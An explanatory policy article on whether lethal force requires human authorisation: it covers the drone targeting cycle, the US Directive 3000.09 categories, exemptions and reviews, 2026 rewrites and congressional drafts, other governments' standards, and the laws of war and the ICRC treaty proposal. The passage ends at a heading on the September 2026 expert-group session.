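# Human authorisation of lethal force and whether engineers will delegate the decision to software

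## The decision to fire and the ways software can take part in it

Human authorisation of lethal force is the requirement that a person decide whether to fire a weapon at a target. Officials usually call this having "a human in the loop". Some weapons now carry software that can recognise a vehicle in a camera image, follow it and steer the weapon into it. The engineers who write this software and the armed forces that buy it therefore now face the practical question of whether it will also make the decision to strike.

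Some people infer from the official assurances that engineers will never build a weapon that decides for itself whether to kill. Others expect engineers to build one deliberately, for narrow situations specified in advance. The disagreement is hard to settle because "the decision to kill" covers several acts, and the two sides often have different ones in mind.

### One drone strike, step by step

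An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to impact. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting manual (2018) divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a small-drone strike in Ukraine, different people carry out these steps. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies through its onboard camera. The strike takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

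Suppose such a crew is covering a road behind the front, and a reconnaissance camera picks up a dark shape under some trees. This is the find step, and it yields only a possible target. To fix the target, the crew must positively identify it (as an enemy armoured carrier, say, and not a tractor), locate it accurately enough to attack, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. Then they track it. If they lose it behind a barn, they will probably have to fix it again.

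The decision comes in the step that the manual calls "target". The commander checks that the carrier is something the unit has orders to attack, that the law of war and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) permit the attack, and that the carrier is not on a no-strike list. The staff estimate the harm to anyone nearby and choose a weapon. The step ends with the go/no-go decision on whether to approve firing at this particular target. The engage step follows, beginning with the order to the pilot. After the impact, the crew assesses the damage and may recommend another strike.

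Under US doctrine, the people running an engagement keep checking the target's identity after approval until the engagement is over, in case something changes that bears on the decision. A drone pilot can act on such a change almost until impact, for example by turning the drone away if a civilian car pulls up beside the carrier. The decision becomes final at launch for a missile that then homes on its own, and for a land mine when a soldier buries it, perhaps years before it explodes.

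Commanders also routinely make parts of the decision ahead of time. For fleeting targets, the Department of Defense advises them to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance, and it accepts a much shorter approval process when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon. The dispute about software is over whether a person or the software applies the advance decision to the object in front of the camera.

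### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires by itself and nobody can intervene.

War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* explains that these terms describe a machine's relationship to a person, not its intelligence. A land mine is among the least intelligent weapons, but it operates with no person in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

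The Pentagon defines a different set of terms in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and halt its attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets, or target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs these categories with the loop terms as follows; the right-hand column applies them to the drone strike.

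| Loop term | US category | The drone strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | The commander picks out this carrier, and the drone may steer itself the last stretch |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The drone picks out a carrier and dives, while the pilot watches and can call it off |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | The drone flies beyond radio range, picks out a carrier and dives |

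The pairing is only rough. A semi-autonomous weapon in the US sense may search for and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time its own shots and guide itself to impact. The operator may select a group instead of a single object, and the Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. So an operator who picks out a column of ten tanks and sends ten munitions at it stays within the semi-autonomous category, even though nobody chose which munition would hit which tank. Sending the same munitions after any tank of a certain model falls outside the category, because the Pentagon does not accept a general class or type of target as a group.

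The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt them down one at a time, the Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether a person selected those targets.

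In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for giving up the loop altogether because it suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. That goes too far for a single shot, where one can usually find out whether somebody approved it. But the criticism is fair when several programs each do part of the work. The useful question then is which task people have handed over.

### Four things that people can hand to software

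The mildest way software can take part is by recommending a target. A program scans reconnaissance video, draws a box round a shape under the trees and labels it an armoured carrier. The commander still decides whether to fire, at least formally, but may be too tired to check the recommendation carefully. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield-management software, includes AI analysis of live video. The ICRC leaves such decision aids out of its definition of autonomous weapons.

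Software takes a bigger part in the decision when it chooses an individual target within a class. Suppose the commander sends the drone to a stretch of road to hit any armoured vehicle it finds there. The commander has picked the target class, and the software picks the vehicle by comparing sensor data with a stored profile, such as a shape or a heat signature. The ICRC's main worry is that, because the software makes this match, the user does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radar emitters in this way from the early 1990s.

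Software can also decide when to fire, based on preset conditions. The crew might pick out one particular carrier and set the drone to strike only after the carrier has left the village. The crew has then authorised the strike on that condition, and the software judges whether it is met. In many weapons, the software also chooses targets within a class. For example, a warship's crew switches on a close-in weapon system, a gun or missile launcher that shoots down incoming missiles. The system then fires at whatever meets its criteria while someone supervises and can cancel.

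The largest decision that people could hand over to software is whether to attack at all. In the running example, software would read all the feeds, conclude that the carrier justified using a drone, and send one. Bondar and Mande expect command software to do this eventually. They argue that the lethal decision happens in the program that commands the drones, not in the drone itself, and they want the Pentagon to treat that program as a weapon system in its own right. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not ban using AI for nuclear targeting, so software could still recommend targets.

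People who argue over whether "the machine decided" are often talking about different items on this list. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, even when proponents describe the weapon as making a "decision". An engineer who says that the drone decided which truck to hit can agree with the ICRC, because the engineer is talking about the choice of a target within a class rather than the decision to attack.

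Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. This raid can also be mistaken for one in which software made the decision, because the drones could keep flying after they lost the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact without a command.

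The meaning of "autonomous" can shift even within one text. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U coming closest, and also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if end-to-end autonomy requires a drone not just to select and engage a target but also to take a goal, plan its own route and work out how to strike. Software needs only the ability to select and engage a target to make the go/no-go decision.

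### The two predictions

Some predict that designers will keep the decision to fire with people, by building weapons that require a person to either pick out the target or approve the shot. They tend to cite responsibility and the unreliability of machines. Others predict narrow delegation, in which designers let software make the decision, but only under conditions fixed in advance, such as a place, a time and a target class. They tend to cite speed and jammed radio links.

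The prediction that people will keep the decision to fire would be wrong if engineers deliberately built a weapon to strike objects no person had picked out, with no person approving the shot. An accident would not refute it, and neither would a program that only recommends or terminal guidance (software that steers a weapon through its last stretch) when the pilot chose the target.

By that test, the unqualified prediction is doubtful, because mines, close-in weapon systems and certain loitering munitions, which circle until a target appears, already select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the ICRC. Anyone defending the prediction has to narrow it, most plausibly to offensive weapons or to weapons that kill people rather than stop missiles. Current practice gives the narrower claim some support. The ICRC also finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons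 only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. But warships have crews, so even under this practice the software can engage targets with people inside.

The prediction of narrow delegation would be less credible if designers had the technology and a pressing use for it but still required approval of each shot. The American company Anduril may be an example. Its Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. If designers instead delegated broadly, producing weapons that roam without limits on place, time or target class, both predictions would be wrong.

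The Altius is difficult to use as evidence because the requirement for approval comes partly from its design and partly from operating procedure. Some weapons that could run autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If engineers build an autonomous mode and an army leaves it switched off, the prediction that designers will not delegate the decision to fire has already failed, even though no software has yet made that decision.

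Both predictions are about what engineers will do, but people often defend them with claims about what may not or should not be done. "May not" states a rule, such as the Senate committee's proposed bar on AI launching nuclear weapons. "Should not" is a moral or legal judgement, such as the ICRC's view that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC calls the matter urgent because it sees military practice moving towards fewer limits. Rules do give some evidence about conduct, since a company that sells to a military has reason to build what that military may buy. But governments can rewrite them, and sometimes the supposed rule does not exist. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) observes that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. The Congressional Research Service also notes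 that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that senior officials have said the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

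## What United States policy requires

Most of the American assurances are based on Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a new version in January 2023. The directive is a Department of Defense policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. By early December the department did not appear to have published it, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

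The directive applies to weapons from design to use in combat, whether or not their software involves AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected AI to play a growing role, though not in every autonomous weapon. The directive does not cover mines, although the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. It also excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion probably covers a stand-alone program that recommends targets to a commander, even when the directive governs the drone that strikes them.

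### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive mainly requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Its glossary defines more than a dozen terms but deliberately leaves this one out, because Department of Defense policy has to cover everything from a ship's missile defence to a homing torpedo. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, American diplomats at the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

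*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. In Sayler's example, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander who sends a drone to attack any enemy tank on a certain stretch of road could therefore meet the standard without seeing the tank that the drone destroys.

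The standard covers how the weapons are designed, and a separate paragraph covers how people use them. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and obey the law of war, any applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander who released the tank-hunting drone over a crowded market could break this rule even if the drone had passed every test.

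Designers must also give operators controls that a trained person can readily understand, feedback on what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements do not guarantee that someone can call off an attack in progress. The Pentagon treats weapons that operators can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so its policy does not rule out a drone that nobody can recall.

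### Testing and the duty to stop

Before a weapon enters service, engineers must verify its hardware and software, and testers must try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, for instance by putting out decoys. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour. For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

The duty to test continues after the first round of operational tests. Suppose a drone has three operating states (searching, tracking and attacking) and an update adds a fourth, in which it waits on a rooftop. Testers must examine the new state. If an update instead changes how the drone moves between states, so that it can return to searching after losing a target mid-attack, they may have to test the whole weapon again.

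The testing must also provide confidence that the weapon will finish an engagement within time, area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone given twenty minutes to search three kilometres of road would have to break off when the time ran out unless it received further input from its operator, which it could not do beyond radio range.

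The prediction of narrow delegation describes limits of this kind, but the directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intended a drone to search a whole province for a week, the search would satisfy this clause, and only the law of war, the rules of engagement and the reviewers' caution could prevent it.

The Pentagon does not expect such weapons to be free of error. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it explicitly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target, including excessive harm to bystanders. If the order is to hit any tank of a certain model, the intention covers every tank of that model, so a strike on one that the commander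 would have spared, had anyone looked, may not count as an error.

The protection that the testing rules offer depends on the people who carry them out. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets the standards for realistic testing, and the Arms Control Association reports that the department's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Two rounds of senior review

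Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the fielding stage.

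Formal development begins fairly late. In a smaller programme, it starts only after the preliminary design review, when engineers have already matured the main technologies. A team can therefore work out how a drone would choose its own targets before anyone senior has agreed that the department should have one. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, which includes sending prototypes to a war but excludes exercises and experiments.

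At the first review, the officials must verify that the planned design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended limits, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps failures rare and contained. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that the system has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators are trained, that there is a way to notice when the battlefield has changed enough to cause failures, and that the legal review is complete. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military staff supports them.

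Neither checklist covers whether a person will approve each attack, so a weapon whose software decides whether to attack can pass both reviews. The weapon has to go through both reviews again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if the military wants to use it on different targets or in a different environment. For example, a drone approved to hunt radars in open desert would need new approvals before it could hunt trucks in a city.

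In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the weapon must still meet the requirements on human judgment and testing, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that it does.

Congress has since added some oversight by law. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Basumallik and colleagues see a gap in the waiver rule because it does not require a new notice when the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond its original expected duration.

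These reports go to committees, and the public cannot tell from the directive how many weapons have been approved. Just Security says the natural reading is that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and that it knows of no reports to the contrary. The lack of contrary reports is the better evidence, because the directive sets out how such a weapon gets approved but does not record whether any has been.

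### What is exempt from senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. The force they apply may be lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets in local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. They must be defending either fixed installations with personnel or platforms, such as ships and vehicles, with people on board. In both cases the defence may be networked, and the weapon need not stand at the installation it protects.
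3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, in line with the Pentagon's separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

The second exemption matters most to the dispute over delegation because it covers lethal weapons that fire without a person approving the shot. A time-critical attack leaves too little time to deliberate, and a saturation attack sends more missiles or drones at once than a crew could handle one by one. In these circumstances the Pentagon accepts the software's decision as routine, provided someone is supervising. The contrived case people raise to show that delegation could be justified has therefore been a standing category in American policy for years.

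"Materiel" means equipment, so a weapon that picks out individual soldiers gets no exemption. But the wording doesn't require the equipment to be empty, so an attacking aircraft with a pilot inside would presumably qualify as a target. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. It could therefore cover a gun on an uncrewed patrol boat even when the attack was slow enough for the supervisor to approve each shot and no American life on board was at risk.

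Exempt weapons are excused only from the senior review and must still meet the judgment standard, pass the tests and undergo legal review. Pentagon procurement rules must also require officials to document why an exemption applies, which they should do once before development and again before fielding.

### Three weapons in the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of its screening questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. The table applies these questions to three new designs: a ship's missile defence, a drone that hunts for tanks of a given model, and a drone that strikes a tank its operator has picked out.

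| Screening question | Ship's missile defence | Drone that hunts tanks | Drone that strikes a chosen tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it only semi-autonomous? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it a supervised anti-materiel defence of crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks? | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Is it a supervised anti-materiel defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | Not needed | No | Not needed |
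| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel? | Not needed | No | Not needed |
| Senior review | None | Before development and before fielding | None |

The missile defence is exempt only while the navy uses it as intended. Without specific approval, commanders in the field may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. A captain could not, for example, decide alone to fire the same interceptors at fishing boats.

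The tank hunter needs approval from the senior officials even if the commander's order names the road, the hour and the model of tank. A model is a type of target rather than a specific group, so the software is still selecting the target. A supervisor who can abort the attack does not exempt the drone either, because it is not defending anything. If the officials approve it twice, the department may field it. American policy therefore provides a procedure for approving an offensive weapon that decides by itself to strike a crewed vehicle, although many people assume it bans such weapons.

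The drone with a chosen target avoids review only if it has no mode for finding targets itself. If its engineers add a function that looks for another tank when the first one disappears into a barn, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval, even if the army promises to leave the function switched off. This requirement depends on what the engineers built as well as on how soldiers use it, so it matters for weapons such as Anduril's Altius, which operators run with less autonomy than it has.

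Other parts of the policy rely more heavily on soldiers. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on and searches the area ahead. The Pentagon classes these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the probability that the seeker will find only targets they have selected. If a second tank drives into view at the wrong moment, the missile may hit a vehicle that nobody chose, but it is still classed as semi-autonomous. Whether a person or software chooses the target can therefore depend on how well the crew timed its shot.

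### Whether an operator has "always been in the loop"

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". But in a statement for the June 2026 NOTUS news article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

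The remark about responsibility matches the directive well, but the claim about the loop does not, at least if the phrase has its usual sense, because the directive allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and exempts some of them from senior review. The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on or send it out. That would be true of every weapon in the table, including the tank hunter, but the public would still not know whether a person or the software chooses the target.

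The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a strategy for making the military "AI-first". Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan, "speed wins", and its statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Arms Control Association reports that Hegseth also told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

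The effect of that clause on autonomous weapons depends on what the law forbids. The directive is policy and does not by itself make a use unlawful. A company that accepts the clause gives up its power to keep its models out of such weapons and relies instead on the law of war and on rules the department can change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, clashed with the Pentagon partly over this in February.

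On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and called for a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI that respects the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on.

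None of this settles when a person must approve a shot. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which resembles having a human on the loop more than in the loop. It criticises rival countries for using AI with little regard for appropriate human oversight but does not specify how much oversight would be appropriate for the United States.

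The rewrite alarmed some in Congress. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the dangers of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A summary on the senator's U.S. Senate website lists questions about friendly fire and about adversaries who might provoke accidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

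Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, was calmer. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military could be trusted to put reliability first. That reasonably answers the worry about accidents, since armies do not want weapons that might attack their own troops. It does less to address the worry about delegation, because the more reliable a tank-hunting drone becomes, the stronger the case for letting it choose the tank. Horowitz seems to recognise this too, and called on Congress to write the central role of humans in decisions about force into law.

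No new text appears to have been published three months after the deadline. The department may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it. A law from the fiscal 2024 defence bill requires it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but does not require it to publish the change. The June memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules that now apply may be secret.

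### The defence bills in Congress

The National Defense Authorization Act was the obvious bill to use for putting the requirements into law, because Congress almost always passes this annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, five days after the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the senior review and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them on its own. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

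The draft still does not define appropriate judgment, but it is more specific than the directive about what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons and to intervene or end an attack. Weapons would also need a fail-safe for taking manual control and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Read literally, these conditions would rule out a drone that flies beyond radio range and chooses which tank to attack, which the 2023 directive allows if the senior officials agree. They still amount to a human on the loop, because the committee did not ask for a person to approve every shot. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

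The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. That would make it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible for a strike, but it would not necessarily change who or what selected the target. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it.

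Both texts were committee drafts in July 2026, and the Arms Control Association said it was uncertain whether the Senate framework would reach final passage. If negotiators drop the framework, the Pentagon will continue to set its own standard.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rules were under revision, Hegseth began to reorganise the forces that would use the weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in its draft bill. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the project's leaders issued a timetable on 30 November under which they plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command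 partly operational by 1 October that year.

Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind. The project's leaders planned to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December, and wrote that if Congress passed no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command's name is weak evidence that the Pentagon intends to hand over the decision to fire to software. Its mission, as quoted by Vincent, is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Many such systems have a remote pilot, and the mission statement contains no rule on who selects their targets. But a command with that mission will have a strong interest in drones that do not each need a pilot's full attention.

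The new command would also fit awkwardly into the 2023 directive. As a combatant command, it would have to use weapons only within the limits of their approvals. But Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing autonomous weapons and submitting them for senior review. Whoever revises the directive will have to decide whether the new command takes on that duty for the weapons it develops.

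## What other governments and international law require

The United States is not unusual in leaving room for software to choose a target. Britain, NATO, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine all publicly accept that people must be accountable for the use of force. But none of them appears to have published a standard for conventional weapons that requires a person to approve each shot.

| Government or alliance | Public standard | Where it puts a person |
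|---|---|---|
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Somewhere in the process, possibly only before launch |
| NATO | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | At no particular stage, provided someone is responsible |
| China | Human control, including the power to suspend the weapon | Somewhere in the process, able to stop the weapon |
| Russia | Human control in a form that each state chooses | Somewhere in the process |
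| Israel | Human judgment over the weapon's whole life | Somewhere in the process, which includes design and testing |
| Ukraine | A responsible human chain of command | At no particular stage, provided someone is responsible |

### How much the national standards demand

The British formula is the easiest to interpret because the Ministry of Defence explained it in its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry wrote that human involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. An officer could therefore comply, as under the American standard, by setting a drone's search area, time limit and target class before launch. Joint Service Publication 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on military AI, uses the looser phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional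 discussion.

NATO's 2021 principles cover every military use of AI, which helps explain why they are so general. Differences between allies' standards can still matter when they fight together. Australia has not yet published an operational standard, and The Cove reports that Australian commanders in a coalition work in practice to whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting software.

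China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than it sounds. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, Chinese diplomats listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they carry a lethal payload, act without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper is usually read as requiring all five. In 2022 China proposed banning such weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, which people can suspend at any time. A drone that hunts tanks beyond radio range fits neither category, because nobody can suspend it but it need not kill indiscriminately or learn anything.

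Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each government to decide how. In its papers for the UN talks, it counts limits on a weapon's targets, operating time and area as forms of control, along with an operator's power to intervene. Russian diplomats have also rejected "meaningful human control" as a political notion with no basis in law. Many states and campaigners want that standard, though philosophers still dispute what it means.

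Israel's diplomats have told the UN talks that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life, from development and testing to the decision to use it. The Israeli military gave a narrower assurance in 2024, after journalists reported on Lavender, a program that helped select people to bomb in Gaza. According to The Cove, its spokespeople called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that such systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". That assurance covers software that recommends targets but does not address whether a drone may choose one in flight.

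Ukraine has endorsed the United States' 2023 political declaration on military AI, which asks governments to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command. Commanders in such a chain can authorise a drone to pick its own target. Ukraine does not appear to have published anything as detailed as the Pentagon's directive.

### What the law asks of whoever decides on an attack

The treaties on the law of armed conflict do not require approval of each shot either, but they place duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains most of these duties. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though they accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

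The rule of distinction allows a commander to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A drone sent to hunt tanks along a road must therefore be able to tell a tank from a tractor. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. A tank on an empty road and the same tank beside a school bus can require different decisions, even if the drone's software recognises the tank equally well in both places.

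The duty of precaution is the hardest to reconcile with autonomous weapons. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means that minimise civilian harm. Armed forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Software complicates this review because it can change afterwards. The Cove proposes that Australia review its targeting software again whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model.

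### Whether a commander can do this before launch

Some lawyers argue that a commander can meet these duties before launching the weapon. The commander can study the road, pick an hour when no civilians use it, restrict the drone to tanks and limit how long it searches. Armies already accept a gap between decision and impact when they fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall. On this view, the people who send the weapon remain responsible for the precautions and for whatever the weapon does.

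Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) objects in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a commander who chooses a category of target has not verified an individual target. Once jamming cuts the drone's radio link, the only human input is what people gave it before launch, when nobody had seen the object it would strike. The makers of machine-learning software also cannot fully predict how it will respond to its surroundings.

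Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "the attack". If it is the whole mission, a person decided on it and could take precautions beforehand, but if each strike is a separate attack, the drone may carry out several that no person specifically assessed. The meaning of "feasible" is also open to dispute. A commander can say that checking the target was not feasible after the link was lost, and a critic can reply that it was feasible to send a different weapon.

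Neither side can give one answer that covers every weapon. The facts have little time to change if a weapon spends ten minutes over an empty minefield, but during a day over a town they could change enough to make the commander's original assessment worthless. The artillery comparison is also limited, because a gunner knows where the shell should land, while the commander of a tank-hunting drone knows only the area and the type of target.

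Castellanos-Jankiewicz illustrates the problem with a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to strike propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The example is better evidence of unreliable flight than of a bad choice of target, since an ordinary missile can also hit the wrong building. But it shows how hard a prosecution would be, because international criminal law generally requires intent and the operators could say they intended to hit only the tanks. The state could still be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no court could convict an individual.

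### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. These bans would rule out the cases in which a judgment made before launch is least reliable. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second ban. States could not develop or use lethal autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profiles otherwise represent people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in existing treaties. The ban would not cover a drone that searches for tanks, even though tanks have crews inside, because the drone's target profile represents a vehicle.

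The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon could select human targets without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or trying to surrender, and the software would have to detect that. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

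For the weapons that remain, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time a drone finds it. A tank is much less likely to change status. This restriction would make the commander's advance judgment more reliable, but a person still would not choose the individual tank.

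### The expert group's report of September 2026

The ICRC was addressing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework under which 128 states ban or restrict particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

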